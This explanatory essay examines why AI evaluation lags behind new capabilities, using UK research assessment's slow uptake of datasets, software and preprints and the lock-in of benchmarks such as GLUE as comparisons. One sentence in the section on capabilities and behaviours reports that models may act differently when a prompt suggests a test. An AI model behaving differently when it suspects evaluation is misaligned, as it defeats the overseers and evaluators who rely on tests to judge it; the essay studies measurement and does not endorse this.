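# Why AI evaluation lags behind new AI capabilities, and what research assessment shows about such delays

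## What does it mean for an evaluation to lag?

Evaluation lag is the time between when a capability or behaviour appears in AI systems and when evaluators routinely measure it. AI evaluation means measuring what AI systems can do and how they behave. Much of it relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, and several benchmarks run together make a suite. An evaluation regime consists of the tests in use at a given time, the bodies that run them and the decisions that depend on the results.

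Developers release new models every few months, but a benchmark has to stay the same across models so that their scores can be compared. Benchmarking therefore always involves some delay. How long the delay is and where it arises depend on what a score is and who uses it.

### How a benchmark produces a score

To run a benchmark of, say, 200 science questions, an evaluator puts each question (an "item") into a prompt, sends it to the model and collects the answer. A grader marks the answers, and the evaluator combines the marks into one number, usually the percentage correct.

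Evaluators make a choice at every step of an evaluation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international measurement network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, goes through these choices in order. The wording of the prompt matters, as does how much reasoning the evaluator lets the model do before it answers. The choice of hosting company also matters, because two hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A simple rule can mark multiple-choice answers. Another language model often grades open-ended answers using a marking scheme, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check a sample of its marks against human ones.

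The rule for combining marks can change the result substantially. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, each independent of the others. An evaluator who averages over attempts gives it 0.3 for that problem. Under the pass@10 rule, which gives full credit if any of ten attempts succeeds, the chance of credit is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The average describes what a user gets from one try, while pass@10 suits someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer.

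Developers use evaluation scores to track progress and to decide what to release. Others, such as purchasing officers who cannot spend a month with each candidate model, use them because they have little else to go on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, and describes benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Governments have also begun to write evaluation into their rules. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test.

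All these readers receive an estimate. For a score of 90% on a 200-item test, the 95% margin of error is roughly four points either way, because a different selection of questions could have produced a different score. A buyer who picks a model that scored 91% over one that scored 90% may therefore be relying on a chance difference. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed the scores of 22 leading models on three common benchmarks and found that generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models, often measure this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

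### Capabilities, behaviours and ceilings

A capability is what a model can do when prompted well, while a behaviour is what it tends to do in use. A model may be able to find an error in a contract but still tend to tell the user that the contract looks fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls behaviours "propensities" and describes current methods for measuring either as unreliable.

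Capabilities and behaviours call for different tests. To measure a capability, evaluators use elicitation, which means reworking the prompts and settings until the model performs at the level they want to study. Evaluators who do too little of this underestimate the model, but if they do too much on the questions that produce the final score, they fit the prompt to the test. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and reserving the rest for the final run. To measure a behaviour, evaluators want the model as ordinary users meet it. This is hard because models may act differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The NAAIMES guide does not cover tests of behaviour.

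A human baseline is the measured performance or completion time of people on the same tasks. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 10% is poor or remarkable.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises scores without improving the ability being tested, much as a leaked exam paper does. One safeguard is to keep the questions private. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) that NIST has started a testing programme in which models have no access to the test data in advance.

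A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by comparing the gap between leading models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. It also distinguishes saturation from stagnation and human-level performance, which people confuse with it. In stagnation, the leading models score alike but well below the ceiling, perhaps because they all lack the same skill. A later model with a new method may pull ahead, making the benchmark informative again. A benchmark can also remain useful after models reach human-level performance. If experts score 65% and three models score 70%, 80% and 90%, all three have passed the human baseline, but the benchmark still ranks them.

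### Five dates

Five dates make the complaint that "the tests are behind" specific enough to check. The table lists them with a hypothetical example, in which a new model starts filling gaps in spreadsheets with made-up figures without labeling them as such.

| Date | What marks it | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | A model first has the capability or shows the behaviour | Month 0: the model goes on sale |
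| First report | Someone describes it in public | Month 5: an accountant writes about it |
| First usable test | Someone publishes a test that others can run | Month 13: a university group releases 400 spreadsheets with known gaps |
| Routine use | Evaluators run the test on new models as a matter of course | Month 23: the large developers report results at each release |
| Use in a decision or rule | A result affects what somebody may buy, sell or release | Month 36: a public purchasing office sets a maximum rate of made-up figures |

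The evaluation lag here is 23 months, and another 13 pass before the measurement has any official effect. For the first five months, the figures looked plausible and nobody checked them. The university group then needed eight months to write the spreadsheets and build a grader that could distinguish invented figures from reasonable estimates. Developers took another ten months to adopt the test because they already had a spreadsheet benchmark, with scores for all their older models, and saw little reason to switch. The final 13 months passed because the purchasing office revises its rules once a year and had just missed a round. A grant to build tests faster would have shortened only the eight months of test building, out of 36 in total.

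In practice, the hardest date to determine is usually when a capability first appeared, because a model can have it for months before anyone tries the right prompt. Often the best available estimate is the release date of the earliest model known to have the capability, and that estimate can become earlier when somebody runs a new test on old models. A usable test can also come before the capability, because researchers sometimes write a benchmark that every current model fails. Any delay after that is in adopting the test.

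### A full scale, a missing test and a worn-out test

People say that evaluation lags in three quite different situations, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

In some cases a test has reached its ceiling, which need not be a failure. If every leading model can add three-digit numbers, near-perfect scores on a benchmark that samples such sums fairly are the correct result. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation a neutral phenomenon for this reason. It becomes a problem when scores bunch together although the models haven't mastered the task, for instance because the test has too few items to register a real difference or covers only the easy part of the skill in its title. Someone then has to build a larger or harder test. Before that, they have to find out whether the models have mastered the task, and they can't tell from the scores alone.

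In other cases a model shows a behaviour for which no test exists, so there is no ceiling or suspicious score to reveal the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that testing before release cannot anticipate every way in which a system will fail, because people use it in so many ways. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses, across more than 300,000 real interactions. A harder medical exam would probably not have helped, because the problem was in something the exam did not measure. Automated grading may make such gaps more likely. NAAIMES warns that grading by machine favours whatever a machine can easily score, and tact, candour or good judgement under pressure are hard to score with an answer key.

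People also go on reporting results from worn-out tests. Akhtar and colleagues looked at 60 text benchmarks, chosen partly for active use, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index depends mainly on how close together the top five scores are, whatever their level, so scores on a few of the 29 may have stalled well below the maximum. Either way, the leading scores are little help in telling which model is better, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that readers who see them without context may take meaningless differences for real ones. An old test can still be worth reporting, because it allows comparison with earlier models and a sudden low score would show that something had broken. Reporting it does harm when someone presents a half-point gain as progress or bases a decision on the ranking.

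### Ogburn's "cultural lag"

In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn (1886–1959) gave a standard early statement of the idea that institutions adjust later than techniques. He proposed that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Tools and industry, which he called material culture, often change first. Laws, customs and policies that fit the old conditions stay in force for a while, and he called this interval "cultural lag".

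Ogburn's most detailed case was compensation for injured workers in the United States. Under the older law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence, which worked tolerably well when tools were simple and accidents few. Machine industry made accidents common. The end of the lag was easy to date because no state compensation law was in force before 1910, and 42 of the 48 states had one by 1921. The start was much harder to date because no accident statistics existed for 1870. Ogburn applied a later rate, about one death a year per thousand workers, to the 3.5 million men then in industrial jobs and got 3,500 deaths, which Ogburn thought enough to justify compensation laws by then. Ogburn put the start between 1850 and 1870 and the lag at about half a century. Germany had adopted such a scheme in 1884, so for much of that time the idea was available but the United States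 had not adopted it. Similarly, an AI evaluation can lag because nobody has built a test or because nobody uses one that exists.

Ogburn admitted that most lags would be hard to measure. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) lists the reasons: adaptation is a matter of degree, many changes are gradual, and it is hard to say which part of a culture is supposed to be adapting. Sociologists criticised the concept from the 1930s onwards, and Ogburn was still defending it in 1957. By then it had entered policy language. In a 1933 report to the US president, a committee whose research Ogburn directed wrote that "social invention has to be stimulated to keep pace with mechanical invention".

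That sentence contains the assumption critics object to most, that there is a right time by which something should have happened. Adam Briggle and Carl Mitcham, in their encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, point out that the slower part of a culture need not "catch up", and that a society can also choose to slow the faster part down. Alter's *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* (1988) argues that the concept lasted partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. Osborne goes furthest in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finding the hypothesis impossible to measure or falsify.

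The objection is a good one, and it applies most strongly to Ogburn's starting point, 1850 to 1870, when he judged that the country *needed* compensation laws. The five dates avoid some of this problem because they start from when a capability appeared and leave open when anyone should have tested for it. An interval of 23 months is then a fact about the record. Whether it was too long depends on what people relied on in the meantime and whether a quicker test would have been any good. A year spent checking that a benchmark measures what its title describes may be worthwhile. Osborne's complaint about measurement still partly holds, since the date a capability first appeared will often remain an estimate.

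Research assessment, the evaluation of work by universities and their scholars, is a useful comparison because that work also keeps changing form, from articles and books to datasets, software and preprints (papers posted before peer review). Its record covers decades, up to the UK's current Research Excellence Framework (REF), so it includes delays that have already ended.

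## How long did research assessment take to count data, software and preprints?

Research assessors accepted new kinds of output fairly early but kept judging people mostly by their articles. UK universities have been able to submit datasets and software to the national assessment since at least 2008. In the 2021 round, scholarly publications still made up 97.6% of their submissions, according to the University of Bristol policy brief *Improving how non-traditionally submitted research outputs are evaluated*.

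Permitting an output is different from counting it. Assessors permit an output when their rules let people submit it. It counts when people submit it, reviewers mark it, and the mark affects a job, a grant or a budget. AI evaluation has the same gap when a research group publishes a benchmark and no developer runs it.

### When each kind of output got in

Computer scientists ran into the problem early. By the 1980s they were publishing much of their best work at selective conferences, where reviewers reject most submissions and papers appear within months. Tenure committee members from other departments could easily mistake a list of these papers for a list of talks. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments in North America, published an advisory memo by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman that urged tenure committees to treat papers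 at leading conferences as serious publications. Web of Science, the commercial database many universities use for citation counts, added indexes of conference proceedings in 2008.

In the UK, engineers moved away from conference papers even though the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), the REF's predecessor, accepted them. Digital Science's *Publication patterns in research underpinning impact in REF2014* (2016) covers 921,254 outputs from five rounds between 1992 and 2014. Engineers favoured conference papers in 1992, the first round with usable data, but began to turn to journal articles as early as 1996. Social scientists also began to turn from books. By 2014 articles were the main output in every field except the humanities. Neither the RAE's managers nor any subject panel had published advice preferring one type of output, but the shift coincided with growing awareness of citation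 counts.

Conference papers seem to have declined less in computing than in most subjects. A table in a document on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site, lists outputs by type and subject, and its subject numbers match those of REF 2014. It appears to show that 1,898 of 7,651 computing outputs, about a quarter, were conference papers and 5,551 were journal articles. That share is still low for a field whose leading figures had argued 15 years earlier that its best work appeared at conferences, although some of the journal articles will be longer versions of conference papers.

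Physicists have posted preprints on the arXiv server since 1991. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began letting grant applicants cite preprints 26 years later, in 2017, and Web of Science launched a preprint index in 2023. The REF has no separate category for preprints, and Solent University's guide to the REF's output categories lists them under "working paper". In the Contracts Finder table, 38 of 6,446 physics outputs were working papers, compared with 168 of 2,600 in economics, where papers can circulate for years before a journal publishes them.

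These low counts are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because a preprint normally becomes an article. Under the output rules in REF 2029 (2025), the guidance for the current round, panels credit material shared by two outputs only once, so a physicist gains nothing by submitting both versions. The preprint category matters mainly for finished work still awaiting journal publication at the deadline.

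Data and software have no such natural successor. Biologists have deposited protein structures in a shared archive since 1971 and DNA sequences in the GenBank database since 1982, so sharing data was common in some fields long before anyone indexed it. Thomson Reuters, which then owned Web of Science, launched its Data Citation Index in 2012. In January 2013, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) changed a heading in the short CV that goes with each grant application from "publications" to "products", and included datasets and software among the products applicants could list. The index and the NSF change each came about 30 years after GenBank began.

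Agreement on how to cite these products came even later. A coalition of researchers, librarians and publishers issued principles for citing data in 2014, and a group within the same coalition issued principles for citing software in 2016. Under both, a citation to data or software should carry the same weight as a citation to a paper. So for a while, NSF applicants could list a dataset that other researchers had no agreed way to cite.

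Journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) in the same period, at a cell biology meeting in December 2012. They released it in May 2013, so both years appear in the literature. Signatories agree to consider the value of datasets and software as well as papers, and not to judge individual papers by the journal impact factor, an average of citations to a journal's recent articles. *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015), an independent review for the UK's funders, counted more than 570 organisations and 12,300 individuals among the signatories by July 2015. The only UK universities among them were Manchester, Sussex and University College London.

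In the UK, 2008 is a cautious starting date for data and software. Times Higher Education's *UK HEIs must embrace the REF’s invitation to improve research culture* gives it as the year the non-traditional categories came in. But Digital Science lists software, art and video among the outputs that RAE panels examined, which suggests that at least some of the categories are older. The categories are broad enough to include operating systems and video games, provided they embody original research, according to the University of Cambridge's guide for researchers.

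| Output | Common by | Admitted by funders and indexes | Counted in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers in computing | 1980s | UK assessment by 1992; Web of Science 2008 | Yes, though apparently only a quarter of UK computing outputs in 2014 |
| Preprints | 1991 onwards in physics | NIH 2017; Web of Science 2023 | Rarely: under 1% of UK physics outputs in 2014 |
| Datasets | 1980s in parts of biology | UK assessment by 2008; Web of Science 2012; NSF 2013 | Hardly at all by 2021 |
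| Software | No firm date, but well before 2008 | UK assessment by 2008; NSF 2013 | 38 of some 191,000 UK outputs in 2014 |

The first column is the least certain because a practice spreads gradually and different fields take it up decades apart, a problem that also troubled Ogburn. The last column is much more certain, at least for the UK, because universities have to declare what they submit.

### What universities sent to the REF

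For the REF, each university chooses a limited number of outputs in each subject, and a panel of academics grades each one for originality, significance and rigour, up to a maximum of four stars. The results inform how the UK's funding bodies distribute around £2 billion a year (REF 2029, 2026). Panels are supposed to assess all forms of output "on a fair and equal basis", according to *Annex K*, REF's glossary of output types for the 2021 round.

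The share of outputs other than publications fell after 2008. *What does Open Research mean for the future of the REF?* (Hettrick, Cleaver and Derrick, 2022) reports that books and other publications made up 94% of outputs in 2008, 97% in 2014 and 98% in 2021. Universities submitted 215,507 outputs in 2008 and 191,232 in 2014, according to the official totals in REF 2014's *Submissions*, so the number of outputs other than publications fell from about 12,900 to about 5,700.

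Research Professional News reported that journal articles made up more than 80% of outputs in 2014, books and chapters 13%, and "all other outputs" 6%. *Submissions to REF 2028 should comprise at least 5% non-traditional outputs* (Baker, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2023) gives 3.0% for non-traditional outputs in the same year. Both can be right, because the 6% covers everything except articles, books and chapters. It would include conference papers, working papers and reports for outside bodies, which most people would call publications. The difference is roughly 5,700 outputs. The Contracts Finder table lists about 2,250 items of those three kinds in only 11 subjects, so they plausibly account for most of the difference.

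Baker and colleagues put the share of outputs other than publications at 2.6% for 2021, while Bristol's figure of 97.6% for publications leaves 2.4%. The difference presumably comes from a few hundred borderline items classified differently in the two counts, and it doesn't affect the argument.

Little of that remainder is data or software. The University of Portsmouth's *The Hidden REF* reports that one institution submitted 31 non-traditional outputs in 2021, 29 of them to the arts and humanities panel. Hettrick and colleagues found 38 software outputs in the whole country for REF 2014, about one in 5,000 outputs, although they estimate that software underpins around 70% of research. Thomson and Derrick write in *We say we value diverse research, but can we assess it?* that the computer science panel has never evaluated a dataset or a piece of software in a REF. The Contracts Finder table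 shows at most ten for that panel in 2014, in a catch-all category that also covers performances and confidential reports.

Jonathan Adams observed that by REF 2014 even arts and humanities researchers were relying more on publications and less on performances, exhibitions and design. He wrote that if this was really the best of UK research, "we are becoming a dull lot".

Besides outputs for grading, REF 2014 asked universities for case studies of research that had affected the world outside universities, each with up to six references to the underlying work. Digital Science found that those references included proportionately more monographs, conference papers and non-print outputs than the submissions for grading did. The mix looked more like that of the 1996 RAE than that of REF 2014. The comparison is imperfect because the references could date back to 1993, when engineers still favoured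 conference proceedings. Still, it suggests that universities knew of valuable work in other formats and chose not to submit it for grading.

### Why permission did not lead to use

Under the current rules, a department submits 2.5 outputs for each unit of its staff volume, so a department with a volume of 40 submits exactly 100, and every dataset it includes takes the place of an article. Suppose that three colleagues review an article before submission and all give it three stars. When they review a dataset, one gives it two stars, another gives it four, and the third is unsure what to read. The dataset may be just as good, but the manager responsible for the result will submit the article because its score is easier to predict.

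Thomson and Derrick describe this as the central difficulty. Universities rehearse the REF internally but can't confidently reproduce the panels' judgement of non-traditional outputs, so submitting them looks too risky. In a working paper, the British International Studies Association (BISA, 2026) makes a similar complaint about politics departments. It wants universities to choose outputs on merit, "not on a speculative calculation of the reputational and financial risks".

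Baker and colleagues think the fear is unjustified. They report that non-traditional outputs earned the top grade about as often as traditional ones in the 2014 and 2021 results. Journal articles did slightly worse than the average output and substantially worse than digital artefacts, which include software and databases. This is useful evidence against the idea that panels mark down anything unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if universities submitted many more non-traditional outputs. A university that submits only the few datasets it is surest of should expect them to do well, but their grades are a poor guide to how the next hundred would do. A chemistry department can also learn little from the good marks exhibitions receive from a panel used to judging them.

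Still, managers don't seem to have followed the grades very closely, even where the sample was large. The share of articles kept growing although monographs had received the highest proportion of four-star grades, according to Research Information's *Investing in academic excellence ‘leads to research impact’*. Articles are quicker to write than monographs and easier to compare with one another, which may have mattered more to managers than the grades.

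Universities also use the same few output types outside the REF, in hiring and promotion, according to Research Professional News. It was reporting on a survey of more than 3,700 university staff by Rand Europe, a research consultancy, for the funder Research England. A young researcher who spends a year on a dataset may therefore lose out both when the university chooses its REF submission and when it hires lecturers.

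#### Reviewers without criteria

Fear of inconsistent marking has some basis. At the 2025 Hidden REF Festival, a gathering for people interested in overlooked research work, the University of Bristol and University of Southampton researchers asked participants to grade non-traditional outputs using the REF's criteria. Participants explained their reasoning aloud while grading, and the team recorded 68 observations. This method has an advantage over a questionnaire, because people asked afterwards tend to describe their reasoning as more orderly than it was.

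Thomson and Derrick report that participants improvised a good deal, stretching the three REF criteria or skipping them. Participants found originality hard to interpret for some types of output. They relied most on rigour because they could tie it to something visible, such as the project's funding or size. They often reduced significance to the question "how international is it?" They also used the prestige of the institution, links to journal articles and download figures, none of which has a logical connection to the criteria. One participant asked whether an output was research at all.

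Scores depended heavily on the description that came with the output. Unlike a journal article, which has a methods section, a website or database may show nothing of the research behind it. Participants gave lower scores when they could not see how the research had led to the output, even though the research may have been good. Participants also applied the criteria more fully to better outputs, so the quality of the assessment varied with the quality of the output.

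The study is limited because its markers were people at a festival for hidden research, without a REF panel's training or time for discussion. Several of the researchers also campaign for wider submissions. But festival-goers sympathetic to such work should have been inclined to mark generously, and they still struggled to say what they were marking. The findings are better evidence that grading is inconsistent than that grades are low, and inconsistency alone may deter a nervous university from submitting such work. Derrick described in a 2018 work how reviewers took similar shortcuts when the impact of research outside universities was a new criterion, so part of the trouble may be that the task is unfamiliar.

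Panels would benefit from more experience with datasets, but they get little because universities submit few. Universities then cite this inexperience as a reason to submit few datasets. This is a small case of path dependence, in which earlier choices make later ones harder to change.

#### Missing citations

Reviewers can look up who has cited an article, but such a record barely exists for data. *Open Research Indicators*, by Howarth, de Waard and colleagues, describes a pilot in which three UK universities and several data companies tried to measure what happens to research after publication. They had planned to concentrate on shared data but soon widened the project to all research outputs, because the available databases did not reliably identify data as a type of output. Universities require researchers to deposit publications for the REF but rarely require them to deposit data, and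 data repositories do not always assign a permanent identifier that others could cite.

Citations record little of the reuse of research data. A 2023 analysis by Krause and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 200 million works, and found only about 85,000 documents with a dataset in their reference lists. Over 95% of the datasets in the catalogue appeared to have no citations. Yet in a 2023 survey of 2,492 researchers by Gregory and colleagues, slightly more than 80% said they had reused other people's data.

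These results are partly compatible, because a few popular datasets could serve many researchers, and people who care about data are more likely to answer a survey about it. But the gap between the results is so wide that a lot of reuse must go unrecorded, for instance when an author thanks a colleague for the data or cites the article that first described it. Anyone who judged a dataset by its citation count would therefore mistake missing citations for a lack of use.

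The Data Citation Index opened in 2012, but indexing alone did not fix this. When Robinson-Garcia and colleagues examined the index in 2015, they found that a single repository supplied most of the data citations. Few authors were citing data in a form that an index could process.

### The 5% Manifesto and the rules for 2029

The Hidden REF started as a competition run by volunteers. Its organisers invited nominations for people and outputs that universities rarely submit, and assembled panels to judge them. The white paper *Shaping the future of research evaluation* dates the first exercise to 2021 and the first festival to September 2023. Part of the aim was to find out whether such outputs could be judged, and Baker and colleagues report that the panels were able to judge them without formal training for the task.

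In 2023 the organisers added a target through the 5% Manifesto, which universities can sign voluntarily. It asks each university to make at least 5% of its outputs for the next REF non-traditional. Baker and colleagues point out that 29.3% of institutions, many of them small, had already passed that mark in 2021. In *Here's why the Hidden REF is still needed*, Derrick and Hettrick (2024) described the universities' response as unenthusiastic. They linked this to financial pressure, which was leading institutions to fall back on the outputs they thought most competitive.

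The percentage target also lets universities choose which kinds of output they use to meet it. Portsmouth's 31 outputs were 2.2% of its total, so it would need about 40 more to reach 5%, and all of them could come from its art and design studios. A university can meet the target without submitting a single dataset. The manifesto would help panels get used to more varied outputs, but it would not necessarily do much for software.

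Meanwhile, the REF's managers have widened the rules and then partly narrowed them. In July 2023 they said that any staff member, academic or not, could contribute outputs, and that departments would submit structured statements explaining their outputs. Baker and colleagues welcomed both changes. By January 2026 the REF 2029 guidance had dropped the statements. Contributors can still come from any profession, including software engineering, but their job description must include an explicit expectation of research activity, which excludes technicians on support-only contracts.

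The same guidance lists software, code and datasets among the eligible outputs. It gives outputs 55% of the overall result, whereas Baker and colleagues had expected 45% or less. It also removes the requirement that every eligible researcher contribute at least one output. That should make it easier for a department to use one of its places for a database built by a whole team, but equally easy to use it for another article by its most prominent researcher.

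The final REF 2029 guidance came out on 11 November 2026. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, welcomes an option to attach a 300-word statement where the research in an output is not evident from the material itself. The Bristol team had asked for more: a standard template of up to 500 words, separate sub-criteria for non-traditional outputs, reviewers drawn from the people who use those outputs, and panels organised by type of output. The REF 2029 team instead stresses consistency, with all four main panels sharing criteria and quality definitions for the first time. Common definitions may reduce differences between disciplines, but a chemist cannot learn from them what makes a database original.

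Universities have until November 2028 to submit, so nobody can know before then whether the new rules have changed what they send. The categories will be at least 20 years old by that time.

### Who could change what

Eligibility was the easiest to change because a few funders controlled it. The NSF let applicants list datasets by changing a heading. The UK's four funding bodies can rewrite the REF's rules between rounds, and did so for 2029. REF 2029 said they skipped a formal consultation on the guidance and panel criteria to keep to the timetable. Citation indexes belonged to companies, which decided when proceedings, data and preprints were worth covering, but whether there were any citations to index depended on authors, editors and repositories.

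University managers in the UK decided which work was assessed, since a panel can only grade what it receives. Nobody required them to submit datasets, and the funding bodies could hardly do so without overriding the academic judgement that the REF exists to reward. The funding bodies have tried encouragement instead. Research England, one of the four, is funding the project behind the Hidden REF from 2025 to 2030 to persuade universities to use categories that it and its predecessors opened years ago.

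A single figure for the delay would therefore mislead. Funders had done their part by 2008 at the latest in the UK and by 2013 at the NSF. The part left to managers and reviewers has taken at least 13 years since then, and has been slower even though it needed no new rule.

### The case for waiting

Some of the caution was sensible. Wilsdon and colleagues spent 15 months examining whether research assessment could rely more on metrics, and concluded that it mostly could not. They compared the grades panels gave individual outputs in REF 2014 with a range of metrics for the same outputs. Individual metrics gave significantly different results from the panels. Nearly all the metrics matched the panels' grades less closely for more recent outputs, which had had less time to collect citations, and coverage was particularly poor in the arts and humanities.

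If citation counts track expert judgement poorly for recent articles, which have the best citation records of any output, they are unlikely to be a better quick measure of new kinds of output, such as datasets. Wilsdon and colleagues found very limited evidence that newer metrics were robustly related to quality, and asked for more experiments before anyone relied on them.

They also worried that once money depends on a poor measure, people start to produce whatever scores well, and the thing being measured can come to mean only what has an indicator. If the REF had begun to reward dataset citations in 2015, it would have used an index in which one repository supplied most of those citations. Researchers would have had good reason to move their data to that repository, whether or not it suited the data, and a later reform would have had to undo the habit. Waiting a few years for a better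 record seems a less harmful mistake than rewarding those citations too early.

But weak indicators don't justify neglecting the outputs themselves. Wilsdon and colleagues wanted expert judgement to remain the primary basis of assessment, with numbers in support. An expert can examine a program or a database without a citation count, much as panels already examine sculptures. Roberts notes that in REF 2029 the arts and humanities panel will not use citation data, and only one of the social science sub-panels will. The panels that won't use it have already graded work without it for years.

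The better defence of the universities is that reviewers also need a standard, and the Bristol observations suggest that many outputs still lack one. Panels develop such a standard mostly by grading a few hundred datasets and arguing about the results, which hardly any panel has had the chance to do.

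## How do AI benchmarks become locked in?

A benchmark is locked in when people keep using it because others do, even when a better one exists. A researcher choosing a benchmark often faces much the same problem as a university manager choosing outputs for the REF. A little-known test may suit the work better, but reviewers, rivals and customers know how to interpret a score on the famous one.

### From a useful test to an expected one

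GLUE, a suite of language tasks released in 2018, became a standard within about two years. Google's researchers reported GLUE scores for BERT, an influential early language model. Anyone with a rival model then had to report GLUE scores too, because a score on another test could not be compared with BERT's. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found that GLUE was used in every paper that proposed improvements to models like BERT and had more than 500 citations.

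Reviewers reinforce the habit. Dehghani and colleagues write that machine learning researchers can expect reviewers to complain, sooner or later, that they did not test their method on a particular dataset or did not get the best score on it. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method's justification largely depends on beating the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. Reviewers can check a score in a table much faster than they can work out whether an unfamiliar test is any good.

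Buyers and investors also want a number they recognise. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that technology executives tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One speaker in Epoch AI's recorded conversation *Are AI benchmarks doomed* thinks people are more or less stuck with benchmarks, despite their flaws, because they want a quick way to compare new models.

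Programmers write software that makes a benchmark steadily simpler and faster to use, as Hardt describes happening with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers also copy one another's code and training settings, and sometimes start from a model someone else has trained. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a latecomer therefore faces an accumulation of tricks, some of which may work only on that benchmark.

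Once a benchmark is widely used, the first team to switch to a new one takes on the most work and risk. It has to run its rivals' models on the new benchmark and tune them fairly, or others won't trust the comparison. If it leaves out the old benchmark, reviewers may suspect it scored badly. The second team can reuse the first team's results. A cautious team will report results on both benchmarks, which is sensible but keeps the old one in use.

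A team with a new kind of method has an even harder time. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that established methods have had years of tuning, which a newcomer must largely recreate to be comparable. Their example is machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997 but statistical systems led until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually vindicated the neural approach, and that it had also lacked data and computing power, so it is hard to say how much of the 17-year delay was due to the benchmarks.

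### Path dependence and the keyboard dispute

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use after the mechanical reasons for it had gone, even though the faster Dvorak layout had been available since the 1930s.

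W. Brian Arthur put the argument into mathematical form in 1989. In a simplified version of his model, a technology is worth *a* + *rn* to the next person who adopts it, where *a* is its value on its own, *n* is the number of people already using it, and *r* is the benefit each of them adds. Suppose an old benchmark is worth 10 to a researcher and a better new one is worth 16, and each earlier paper with comparable results adds 1. If 40 papers have used the old test and none the new one, the next researcher gets 50 from the old test and 16 from the new one, and stays with the old. So does everyone after that, even if they all know the new test is better. If the 40 papers had used the new test instead, the next researcher would get 56 from it.

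In Arthur's model, adopters also have different preferences and arrive in random order. The preferences of the few who happen to arrive first can therefore decide which technology wins, and later adopters join the majority even if they would have preferred the other technology.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example in 1990. They found the evidence for Dvorak's layout weak, partly because Dvorak seemed to have been involved in the best-known trial. They also cited a 1956 test in which retraining typists brought no advantage. In later work they argued that staying with an old standard is inefficient only if people could have known of a better one and switching would have been worth the cost. If the gain is large enough, somebody has a reason to organise the switch. For example, a keyboard manufacturer could offer free retraining.

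Their argument applies to the invented benchmarks too. Suppose rerunning the 40 older models costs 3 each, or 120 in all. The better test gains 6 per paper, so the gains cover this cost after 20 papers. If researchers will have moved on to another problem by then, they are right to keep the old test. The part about organising a switch applies less well, because people who build benchmarks usually give them away and so have no sales revenue with which to pay others to switch. A large developer could afford to pay, but it may prefer a test on which its own models do well.

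Heavy use of one test is not enough to show harmful lock-in. It also matters whether researchers passed over a better alternative.

### What researchers used between 2015 and 2020

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) was the first quantitative study of benchmark use across machine learning. Its data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue that Facebook researchers created and volunteers largely filled. The team downloaded the catalogue in June 2021 and collected 60,647 papers associated with its 4,384 datasets. To measure how concentrated dataset use was, they analysed 26,691 of these papers, in 133 research areas such as image classification and machine translation.

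Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if the papers in an area use all its datasets equally, and close to 1 if nearly all of them use the same one. For *n* datasets, where *xᵢ* is the number of uses of dataset *i* and *x̄* is the average, the formula is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct a bias in small samples. In an area with four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each, the corrected figure is 0.60.

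That was also the median across research areas in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each area. The change was smaller in language processing, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended somewhat on the choice of statistical model.

They also measured borrowing, which is when researchers use a dataset built for one task to work on another. ImageNet, for instance, was built for recognising and locating objects, but researchers later used it to judge systems that generate images. The table gives the median across research areas. Its first column counts datasets and its second counts papers' use of them, so the two need not add up to 100%.

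| Field | Share of datasets made for the area itself | Share of use going to datasets from other areas |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Computer vision | 53.3% | 71.9% |
| General methods | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| Language processing | 76.0% | 27.4% |

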